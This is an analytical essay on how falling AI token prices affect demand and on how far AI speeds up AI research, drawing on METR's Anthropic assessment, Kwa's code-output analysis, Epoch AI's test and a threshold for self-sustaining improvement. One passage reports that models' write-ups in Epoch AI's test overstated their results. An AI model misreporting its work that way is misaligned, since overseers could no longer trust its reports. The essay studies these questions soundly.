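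However, the three-quarters figure can't show that this happened, because shares must add up to 100%. Of every 100 tokens used before the discount, 0.7 went to Luna and Terra and 92.9 to rivals. If Luna and Terra had then gained 7.7 entirely new tokens and nobody had switched, their share would have risen to 8.4/107.7 = 7.8%, as observed, and the rivals' share would have fallen to 92.9/107.7 ≈ 86.3%. That is a loss of 6.6 points, more than the rivals actually lost. In fact, use of models from outside OpenAI rose gently during the discount.

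Some customers surely switched. The programmer Simon Willison moved a demonstration site from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to Luna after the July cut made Luna cheaper. Another kind of switching doesn't show up in OpenRouter's shares. The 50% discount applied only on OpenRouter, so developers who had been paying OpenAI directly had a reason to send their traffic through OpenRouter. Their tokens would add to OpenRouter's traffic but not to OpenAI's total or the load on its chips. Measuring switching properly would require following individual customers across all their suppliers.

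### How much of this began with the 20% saving

The July chain started with Sol making the serving software more efficient, so it is tempting to credit Sol with the 13.8-fold rise in Luna's use. But the reported savings were far smaller than Luna's price cut. Measured in logarithms, so that successive cuts add up, the 20% saving covers ln 1.25 / ln 5 ≈ 14% of it, or about 23% with the separate gain in token generation. (Terra's list price fell by only 20%, which the saving alone could account for.)

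OpenAI faced competitive pressure from Microsoft as well as from Chinese companies. The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut* notes that Microsoft had begun promoting its own models as a cheaper alternative to OpenAI's.

If OpenAI had passed on only the 20% saving, and Luna's elasticity were 1.14, use of Luna would have risen by a factor of 1.25^1.14 ≈ 1.29. That is 0.29 extra units instead of 12.8, so crediting Sol with the whole rise would overstate its effect by a factor of more than 40. Assuming that the saving applied fully to Luna and came from using less compute per token, compute use would have changed by a factor of 1.29 × 0.8 ≈ 1.03, a rise of 3%. This would barely qualify as the Jevons paradox in its original sense. With an elasticity of 0.9, compute use would have fallen slightly.

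### One seller and the whole market

One seller's elasticity should exceed the market's because a seller that cuts its price alone also takes customers from its competitors. In a hypothetical market, ten companies host the same model and sell 100 tokens each. If one cuts its price by 10% and sells 112, its elasticity is about 1.1. Of the 12 extra tokens, 9 are sales taken from the other hosts and 3 are new demand. If all ten cut their prices by 10%, none takes customers from the others, so each gains only the 3 new tokens and the market's elasticity is about 0.3.

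Demirer and colleagues' data resemble this example because they cover open-source models, which anyone can download and host, so several companies sell the same model at different prices. This helps separate the effect of price from that of quality. Better models tend to cost more and also sell more, so a simple comparison across models makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are. Without controls for model quality, Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.55. Comparing hosts of the same model raises the estimate to 1.08. Their preferred estimate, which also accounts for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity, is 1.11.

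The estimate of 1.11 has a standard error of 0.22, which gives a 95% range of roughly 0.7 to 1.5. Part of the response may come from software, because OpenRouter picks a host partly on price when customers don't choose one themselves. More importantly, 1.11 is the elasticity facing a single host. The elasticity for the whole market must be lower, so the paper argues against the Jevons paradox in the short run even though its estimate is above one.

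*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis at New York University, covers models from all the main companies. List prices of individual models hardly moved between August 2025 and February 2026, so Lisk grouped them into 20 broader products, such as one company's flagship models, whose average prices did move. The resulting elasticity is 0.78, but it depends on a guess about how much AI use takes place outside OpenRouter, and a different guess raises it to 1.10. Because the break-even elasticity of 1 lies between these estimates, it remains unclear from the thesis whether price cuts raise spending.

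It is more informative about which products compete with each other. A change in one product's price affects products of the same kind (open-source or proprietary) about 15 times as much as it affects products of the other kind. If that still held in the summer of 2026, Luna would have taken customers mainly from other proprietary models.

OpenAI said its revenue from businesses grew by 32% between June and July 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, notes that this growth seems to have come from a larger share of the market. A price cut that wins customers from Anthropic gives OpenAI more money for chips but leaves Anthropic with less.

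### Short run and long run

Customers need time to respond to a lower price. A company may have to redesign a product, test it and persuade its staff before cheaper tokens change what it does. Demirer and colleagues measure day-to-day responses and accept that years of falling prices could have a much bigger effect.

Spending on AI has grown while prices fell. *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the price of a token has dropped by more than 90% since 2023, yet one index of spending on language models doubled between late 2025 and June 2026. It also cites the consulting firm Bain, which found that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while the number of tokens used grew by 450%, to 5.5 times its earlier level. Putting Bain's figures into the formula gives an elasticity of ln 5.5 / ln 2 ≈ 2.5. The same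 figures imply that spending rose to 5.5 × 0.5 = 2.75 times its earlier level.

That 2.5 is not a price elasticity, because the product changed as well as the price. Models became able to do harder tasks, companies upgraded to them, and agents used more tokens per request. These changes would have raised demand even at a constant price. In Demirer and colleagues' figures, the lowest price for a model of GPT-4's standard fell about 1,000-fold in two years, but the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly level through 2025 because they kept moving to better models. Token use on OpenRouter grew enormously that year, which a nearly constant price can't explain.

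Some prices rose. Tunguz points out in *There's not enough AI* that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5, and that the price of Google's flagship rose from $1.50 to $12 over four generations. The price of a given capability can fall while the price of the best available model rises, so a forecaster has to say which price the link starts from.

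Growth in AI spending slowed in the second half of 2026 among customers of Ramp, a company that provides payment cards to businesses. Their spending on tokens jumped by 42% in July but rose only 1.5% in August–September, according to UA.News' *Spending on AI tokens rose only 1.5% in August–September*. Freedom Bunker's *It's Very Clear In The Data* (2026) reports that Ramp's co-chief executive, Eric Glyman, said in November that the "Jevons paradox broke", though he allowed that this might be temporary.

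In September, Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian raised summer holidays as a possible cause in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. A month later, *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* rejected a seasonal explanation because token use had kept rising. Customers were still interested but were paying less for each token.

Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that in October AI spending rose by 1.65% while the average price per million tokens fell by 21%. If token spending moved in line with AI spending, token use rose by a factor of 1.0165/0.79 ≈ 1.29. This gives a rough elasticity of ln 1.29 / ln(1/0.79) ≈ 1.1, close to the break-even value of 1. But this assumes that the lower price caused all of the growth. If use would have grown by 10% that month anyway, the price accounts for a factor of only 1.29/1.10 ≈ 1.17, and the elasticity falls to about 0.7.

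The average price is hard to interpret because it falls when customers move to cheaper models, even if no seller changes a price. Roytburg reports that the most advanced models' share of use among Ramp's customers fell from about 53% in early August to 45% in September. Some of the fall in the average price therefore came from customers deciding how much capability they needed. Glyman similarly explains the slowdown by saying that once a model is good enough for accounting, a more capable one adds little, so customers choose to save money. Spending in Ramp's sample is also concentrated, with 1% of businesses accounting for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic.

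Agents that work around the clock could still raise the long-run response, but Ramp sees little sign of them so far. If agents were running unattended, the weekend share of token use should be growing. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports that Sunday's share instead fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of ordinary card payments. Agents may still do a lot of unattended work on weekdays, which this test would miss.

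An elasticity a little below one seems the most defensible starting point for forecasting the whole market over the next year. If the elasticity is 0.8 and prices halve, token use rises by a factor of 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74 and spending falls to 0.87 of its old level. For AI companies' combined revenue to double in that year, demand at any given price would have to grow 2/0.87 ≈ 2.3-fold. That growth would have to come from better models and new uses, whose effects on demand have their own elasticities.

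## Measuring how far AI speeds up AI research

Future demand for AI depends heavily on better models, so the next link to measure is AI's effect on the research that produces them. Published figures for this effect in 2026 range from no gain to a factor of 12. They differ so widely partly because people use "speed-up" for four different quantities: how fast someone finishes one task, how much a worker gets done overall, how much research a laboratory completes, and how fast the capability of its models grows.

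### From one task to a better model

Suppose a researcher spends half the working week writing code and the other half choosing experiments, reading results and talking to colleagues. AI makes the coding ten times faster, but the other work takes as long as before. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 50/10 + 50 = 55 hours, so the researcher works 100/55 ≈ 1.8 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, the project would still take 50 hours, so the researcher could work at most twice as fast.

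This calculation assumes that research always needs code and other work in the same proportions. In practice, researchers change the mix when code becomes quicker to write. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports one researcher's account to METR of how this happened at Anthropic. Coding a single idea could once take a day or two, so some experiments were never run, but with AI's help staff now test far more ideas.

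How much this helps depends on whether extra code can stand in for the other work. Economists measure that with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which is 0 when two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions and rises as they become easier to swap. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR uses a standard formula for the output of a researcher who divides the hours in the best possible way:

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

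Here U is output relative to its level before AI, β is the share of time that coding took before AI, and g is the speed-up in coding. With β = 0.5 and g = 10, U is 1.8 again when σ = 0, and 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 = 5.5 when σ = 2. When σ = 1, the exponent would require dividing by zero, and the formula becomes g^β, or √10 ≈ 3.16.

A laboratory also needs compute to run its experiments. Kwa uses a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt, in which research output is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With the same compute, researchers who are 3.16 times as productive complete 3.16^0.55 ≈ 1.88 times as much research.

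The last step is from research to capability. Models improve because research produces better methods and because companies train them with more compute each year. If, for illustration, research accounted for half of the yearly gain, 1.88 times as much research would make capability grow 0.5 × 1.88 + 0.5 ≈ 1.4 times as fast.

| | σ = 0 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up in coding | 10 | 10 | 10 |
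| Share of time then spent coding | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| Worker's output | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| Laboratory's research output, with the same compute | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Growth of capability | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

In the first column, a tenfold gain in coding speed makes capability grow 20% faster. The table leaves out later effects, such as the better model speeding up the next round of research.

### Timing people at work

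A randomized trial is the cleanest way to measure speed on a task. METR ran one in early 2025 with open-source developers, randomly choosing which of their tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

That finding of a slowdown is now out of date, since the trial tested AI from around the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gap between people's beliefs about their speed and their measured speed still matters, because most of the later evidence comes from asking people.

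METR ran a second trial with late-2025 models. Among developers who returned from the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, making them about 1.2 times as fast (1/0.82). Among new recruits, tasks took an estimated 4% less time. Both confidence intervals include zero (the first runs from 38% less time to 9% more), so neither result alone establishes a gain.

METR nevertheless thinks that AI probably did speed these developers up, and perhaps by much more than it measured. Selection can hide a speedup if the developers who gain most from AI refuse to risk working without it. Suppose half of all developers work three times as fast with AI and refuse any task they might have to do without it, while the other half gain nothing. Only the second half would take part, and the trial would find no effect. Kwa adds that developers came to prefer working with AI so strongly that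 METR could no longer measure its effect with a randomized trial. Task times also stop being a meaningful measure once a developer has several agents working at the same time, because the hours for different tasks overlap.

### Asking them instead

METR (2026) surveyed technical workers about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question.

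The two can differ because people use AI for tasks they would never have spent the time to do without it. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and completely redoing a project's statistics for one check. If AI lets someone build a dashboard in one hour instead of 20, the speed-up is 20-fold. But if the dashboard is worth no more than an hour of ordinary work, that hour produced no more value than it would have without AI.

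When asked the same question about each date, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The March 2025 estimate falls close to the period in which METR's trial measured a slowdown. The two results don't contradict each other, because the people and the work were different, but the slowdown is a reason to discount the respondents' answers somewhat. METR found the responses broadly consistent with one another, but this is limited evidence that they are accurate, because people who share a mistaken impression would also give consistent answers.

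Anthropic's staff report larger gains. In a company survey in March 2026, the median respondent reported producing 4 times as much output with AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the most capable internal model were reporting about 12 times as much by October, twice what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The October figure comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

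Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises basic questions about the March survey, such as what the question was and how long people spent answering it. METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic survey in its review of the company's February risk report. It objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative.

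By Greenblatt's rule, if researchers produced 12 times as much, the same compute would support 12^0.55 ≈ 3.9 times as much research, and progress that fast should be obvious in the models. METR estimates that Anthropic's actual pace has increased by a factor of about 2. The staff who reported the figure of 12 were probably describing how quickly they finish the tasks they now give to AI, which is the first of the four quantities, not the second.

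### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa bases the estimate on a count of merged code rather than on opinion. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If σ = 1 and researchers spent half their time coding before AI, this implies 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times the output per researcher.

The attraction of counting code is that the answer hardly depends on σ. Knowing only that coding became ten times faster left a range from 1.8 to 5.5. Kwa's results for an eightfold rise in code are much closer together:

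| σ | Speed-up in coding needed | Share of time then spent coding | Worker's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

In the top row, code is a poor substitute for other work, so researchers move most of their hours elsewhere. To produce 8 times as much code in the remaining hours, they must have become far more productive per hour of coding. In the bottom row, they move their hours into coding, so a much smaller speed-up is enough. The two effects nearly cancel, partly by luck, because 8 is close to e² ≈ 7.4, the rise in code output at which they cancel best. A value of σ = 0 is impossible here, because code output could then at most double, limited by the other half of the work.

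The result depends on the share of time that coding originally took. Kwa fixes that share at 50%, roughly the median of what colleagues and others found reasonable, and says a fuller analysis should vary it. At 30% the result is 8^0.3 ≈ 1.9, and at 70% it is 8^0.7 ≈ 4.3, a far wider range than the one in the table.

Code may also have become wordier, so that each line accomplishes less. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote about 1.83 times as many lines for their tasks when they could use AI, with an interval from 1.22 to 2.57. If the same holds at Anthropic, the eightfold rise shrinks to 8/1.83 ≈ 4.4, and the researcher's output to √4.4 ≈ 2.1. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this, because output per person jumped from 2.5 to 5.8 times the old level in a single quarter, when AI was already writing most of the code.

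Some of the new code may hardly matter. One reader of the forum version of Kwa's analysis commented that their team tests more product ideas than before but finds good ones about as often. AI probably also helps most with routine code, and allowing for this lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. However, a speed-up of 1.3 times in everything besides coding would raise the basic estimate to 2.83 × √1.3 ≈ 3.2.

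Kwa estimates that coding agents alone multiply output per researcher by about 2.5, and notes that others at METR disagree. Under Greenblatt's rule, this would give 2.5^0.55 ≈ 1.7 times the research, and a doubling would take about 3.5 times the output per researcher. The 1.7 figure is closer than 2.5 to what Anthropic reported at the time. In April 2026, the company put its overall acceleration "well short of" a doubling and described it as concentrated in engineering rather than research judgement. Anthropic did not publish its method, so outsiders cannot tell whether its own number was close to 1.7 or far below it.

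### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on a laboratory's pace. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's records and interviewed around 15 employees.

METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents, code output and internal surveys. It did not try the unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic refused a small number of requests for data and, midway through the review, dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety.

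METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they rose afterward. It dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, so that it could put unreleased and released models on the same timeline. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

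From public models alone, thezvi points out, one could argue that Claude Mythos caused a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. The scores of three unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026, make a lasting change in slope more plausible, and the estimate rose from 1.7 to 1.9.

But the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumptions behind the index. The index has no natural unit, so the distance between hard tests depends on the assumptions of the statistical model used to build it. Stretching the top of the scale makes recent gains look larger. When METR tried other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

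Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may understate how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. An unusually slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 would also inflate the ratio, as would fitting two straight lines if another curve describes the trend better. When Epoch AI tested whether AI capabilities in general had accelerated, it compared seven shapes, including a single straight line and several curves that steepen gradually.

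METR also used evidence outside the index to reach its overall judgement that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is wider than the statistical interval and a better guide to the uncertainty. The judgement covers well-specified tasks, whose results someone can grade, and METR is unsure how far it extends to open-ended work.

### Why the pace changed

After seeing Anthropic's figures, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. AI companies had been increasing training compute for years, but steady growth in compute produces a steady rise in capability, so compute could explain the acceleration only if it had started growing faster. For example, if tripling the training compute adds 5 points to a model's score, then tripling it every year adds 5 points every year.

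Several possible causes of the acceleration remain. One employee said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the spring jump, to human research done without much help from the weaker AI of the time. METR accepts that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but thinks that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

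With the old pace set at 1, the new pace is 1.9. If AI caused 80% of the increase, it added 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so without AI the pace would have been about 1.2. The 80% is METR's subjective estimate, based on the interviews, the surveys and internal data that readers can't see. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the true share is below 50%. METR ruled out the compute that trains the final models, but researchers also use compute to test their ideas, and a company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more of it. As a rough estimate, Greenblatt's rule attributes 55% of the growth in research output to labour and 45% to compute if research compute grows in step with labour. Applying that 55% to METR's 80% leaves 44%.

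This dispute is partly about what to count as AI's contribution. If Anthropic bought the extra research compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI also indirectly caused the contribution from compute. METR's higher figure could then be the right answer to how fast Anthropic would be moving if it had never used AI. Tadepalli's lower figure is closer to an answer to how fast it would be moving if it had used AI but bought no extra research compute. The second question matters more to a government considering restrictions on compute.

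### What readers cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it said that they did. The material included detailed estimates of AI's contribution to model development, data on algorithmic improvements, intermediate training measures and projections for future models, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026).

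The public evidence is therefore stronger on whether progress sped up than on why. Readers can examine the slope and how it might mislead, but they have to take the 80% figure on trust. METR says that the public must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticizes redactions.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is serious if the speed-up is as dangerous as METR fears, but it also means that the evidence will be hardest to get when the speed-up is largest.

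An earlier episode shows why outside access is still useful. In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and said it was plausible that it had already passed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was literally true of that figure but gave readers the wrong impression. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

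### Google DeepMind's steady pace and Epoch AI's test

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI wrote most of the company's production code, yet its internal capability index kept rising at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

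This is the same kind of quantity that METR measured at Anthropic, the growth of capability over time, so the contrast is real. Both results could still be right, because the two companies may be progressing differently. Anthropic may use AI more heavily in research, or may have started from a slower pace. The companies also use different indexes, and METR's experience with AECI shows how much the way an index is built can change the result.

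Google DeepMind also reports that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. This figure measures how independently AI works, and is only weak evidence about speed, since someone who steers an agent for ten minutes may save a day of typing.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, later gave a different impression in an interview covered by The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. Both statements could be true. If models improve by 10 points a year, and AI's contribution grows from 1 point to 4 while the contribution of everything else falls from 9 to 6, AI becomes a major factor without any change in the pace. But the October report explained the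 one above-trend result without mentioning AI's help, which is hard to reconcile with the interview unless Kavukcuoglu meant newer models. The October report is better evidence because it refers to a measured trend.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether AI can do research by itself. Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether AI can invent such a method.

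That 15% is compatible with METR's 1.9, because Epoch AI's test left the models to come up with the important idea, whereas at Anthropic people still choose the direction and AI does much of the work of trying things out. METR found the same limit at Anthropic, where AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although staff described early signs that this might change. The first table above shows how both results can hold, since a laboratory gets 1.4 to 2.6 times as much research even if AI helps only with coding.

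Estimates conflict more sharply over how much more each researcher produces. Anthropic's staff say 12 times as much, while Kwa's method gives about 2.5 times. The dates explain some of the gap, since Kwa used code from the second quarter and the staff were polled in October. But if staff had reported about 6 times with Mythos 5, the earlier polls were already more than double Kwa's estimate. The lower figure deserves more weight because developers overestimated their speedup when METR last compared their beliefs with measured times.

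A reasonable starting point for a forecast about Anthropic is that AI doubles the pace of work on well-specified tasks, with METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times around that estimate. Applying the same doubling to every AI company would contradict the only trend Google DeepMind has reported for itself.

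## Working out whether a loop sustains itself

Anthropic's doubled pace suggests that AI is feeding back into its own development, but the feedback could be too weak to keep progress accelerating on its own. Cunningham and colleagues call progress a *self-sustaining acceleration* if it would keep getting faster even with the number of researchers and the stock of chips fixed. To test for this, they multiply the elasticities along each path by which better algorithms lead to further improvements, add the products and compare the total with one.

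### Multiply, add, compare with one

The simplest version has one stock, algorithmic efficiency, and one flow, the yearly improvement in it. The stock affects the flow in two ways. Past discoveries can directly make new ones easier, by giving researchers better tools, or harder, because the easy ones have already been made. In the core feedback loop, better algorithms produce a more capable model, which then finds further improvements.

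Suppose 1% more efficiency directly raises the yearly improvement by 0.3% and also raises capability by 2%. Suppose also that each 1% gain in capability raises the yearly improvement by 0.25%. The core loop then has a strength of 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, and the total elasticity is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8.

The growth rate of efficiency is the yearly improvement divided by the stock. If the stock rises by 1% and the improvement by only 0.8%, the growth rate falls slightly. With a constant total elasticity E, it changes by a factor of

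(new efficiency / old efficiency)^(E − 1)

The table applies this to a tenfold rise in efficiency. Its times are based on an initial growth rate that would triple efficiency in a year.

| Total elasticity | Growth rate after a tenfold rise, relative to before | Years for the first tenfold rise | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10^−0.2 ≈ 0.63 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| 1.0 | 10^0 = 1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
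| 1.2 | 10^0.2 ≈ 1.58 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

The core loop in the example is reinforcing, but growth still slows. Without the loop, the total elasticity would be 0.3, and a tenfold rise would cut the growth rate to 10^−0.7 ≈ 0.20 of its old value instead of 0.63. So after the rise, growth is about three times as fast with the loop as without it. The philosopher Toby Ord likewise allows that self-improvement could bring important gains in capability that fall short of explosive progress.

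In the bottom row, each tenfold rise in efficiency takes so much less time than the last that the times add up to a finite total. The calculated efficiency becomes infinite after about 4.6 years. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this kind of growth in capability. In practice, some input would run short and the elasticity would fall before then.

In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the direct path alone has an elasticity well below one, so steady progress has needed more and more research. Studies of software and AI algorithms have found the same. Whether AI research can accelerate by itself therefore depends on how much the other loops add.

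### The 15% threshold

Nobody can observe most of these elasticities directly, so Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition. They combine researchers, compute for experiments and inference compute used in research into a single quantity called research effort, and assume that capability speeds up discovery by raising it. The core loop then sustains itself if

(return to research) × (response of effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

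The return to research already accounts for the direct path. In the example above, the direct path supplies 0.3, so the core loop needs a strength of 0.7. Its strength is 0.5, so the product is 0.5/0.7 ≈ 0.71, or 71% of the strength it needs.

The first factor, the return to research, can be estimated from past growth. If efficiency grows at a steady rate, growth in effort must exactly offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas, so the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that efficiency triples every year. Growth in effort is the average growth of its inputs, weighted by spending. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown by a factor of 2 to 3 a year and the world's stock of AI chips by a factor of about 3.3, so they assume that effort triples too. The return is therefore ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. AI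 companies don't publish each input's share of spending, but the shares don't affect the average if every input grows equally fast.

The third factor, 6.5, comes from comparing models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index with their training compute. Multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) is associated with a gain of 6.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms and more training compute are interchangeable, so tripling efficiency adds 6.5 × ln 3 ≈ 7.1 points.

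That leaves the response of effort to capability, for which they have almost no evidence. They therefore solve for the value it would need:

1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

For the loop to sustain itself, each extra index point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive. The size of an index point is arbitrary, but it doesn't affect the result because the threshold scales with it. If points were half as large, the 6.5 would become 13 and the threshold would fall to about 7.7% per point.

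To estimate how close AI companies might be, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its coding agent in February 2025, with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear gain at the start of this period and the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff later reported at the end. The gain per point is then 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, or 9%. Its logarithm is ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087, so the core loop has 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 ≈ 0.56 of the strength it needs to sustain itself.

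### How much the inputs could change the result

The fourfold gain is probably the weakest number in this calculation. Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely an overestimate, and it comes from the report on Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points come from a different model. It also describes the output of workers, who are only one input to research. Under Greenblatt's rule, a fourfold gain with the same compute would yield 4^0.55 ≈ 2.1 times as much research, or about 5% per point.

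However, 9% is an average over 16 points, and the threshold applies to the next point. If staff productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last 4, the recent gain would be 19% per point (2^(1/4) ≈ 1.19). Cunningham and colleagues do think the response is increasing.

The 6.5 looks somewhat high. If efficiency triples each year and training compute grows 4.5-fold, a value of 6.5 implies a yearly gain of 6.5 × (ln 3 + ln 4.5) ≈ 17 points, but Epoch AI has measured 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. A value of 5.4 would match that measurement. Newer models have both more compute and better algorithms, so a comparison across models may attribute to compute some of the gains that came from better algorithms.

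The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Extra effort needed per point | Strength of the core loop, relative to what it needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 0.56 |
| Efficiency grows 2.5 times a year | 18% | 0.47 |
| Efficiency grows 10 times a year | 7% | 1.18 |
| Inference is a tenth of research spending and grows 100-fold in a year | 20% | 0.43 |
| Capability's response to efficiency is 5.4 | 19% | 0.47 |
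| Effort rises by 5% per point instead of 9% | 15% | 0.31 |

The tenfold figure reverses the conclusion. It can't be dismissed as an outlier, because it is one of the published estimates Cunningham and colleagues list and it covers all of model development, whereas their preferred threefold figure covers only pretraining, the first stage. The fourth row is a guess prompted by an OpenAI report that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months.

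Errors in the three factors compound because the factors are multiplied together. If the true value of each could be 30% below or above its estimate, the true product could be anywhere from 0.7³ ≈ 0.34 to 1.3³ ≈ 2.2 times the estimated product, or from about 0.19 to 1.2.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate the missing response without surveys. Older data imply that one index point is worth about as much as running 15–30% more copies of an AI researcher. The effect on total effort is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running the copies. For total effort to rise by 15% per point, that share would have to be at least half (0.15/0.30), and it is probably far lower. Together with the doubts about the fourfold gain, this makes it more likely than not that the core loop was below the threshold in mid-2026, though not by a reliable margin.

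### Why METR's figures don't fit into the formula

METR's November report includes a newer figure, the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in October. It refers to an unreleased model, which is presumably well over 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the model were 25 points ahead, the response would be ln 12 / 25 ≈ 0.10. Replacing the fourfold gain with the twelvefold gain but keeping the 16 points gives ln 12 / 16 ≈ 0.155, which is almost exactly the threshold but probably too high.

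METR's main result, that capability is growing 1.9 times as fast, is better evidence, but it doesn't show whether the acceleration is self-sustaining. A test of that would hold inputs such as staff and compute fixed, and Anthropic was adding both during the period the result covers.

A loop below the threshold can double the pace. Suppose outside inputs keep growing steadily and the core loop has half the strength it needs. Each extra unit of growth in efficiency produces another half unit, which produces a quarter, and so on, for a total of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Efficiency growth eventually levels off at twice the pace it would have without the loop. A loop above the threshold could look the same for a while. To tell them apart, a forecaster would need to know whether the pace kept rising after hiring and purchases of compute had stopped.

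The return to research is also hard to measure, because the shortcut for estimating it assumes steady growth. If METR is right that growth has sped up, the shortcut no longer works for Anthropic. Anthropic's data on algorithmic improvements would help, but the company has redacted them.

### The economic loop

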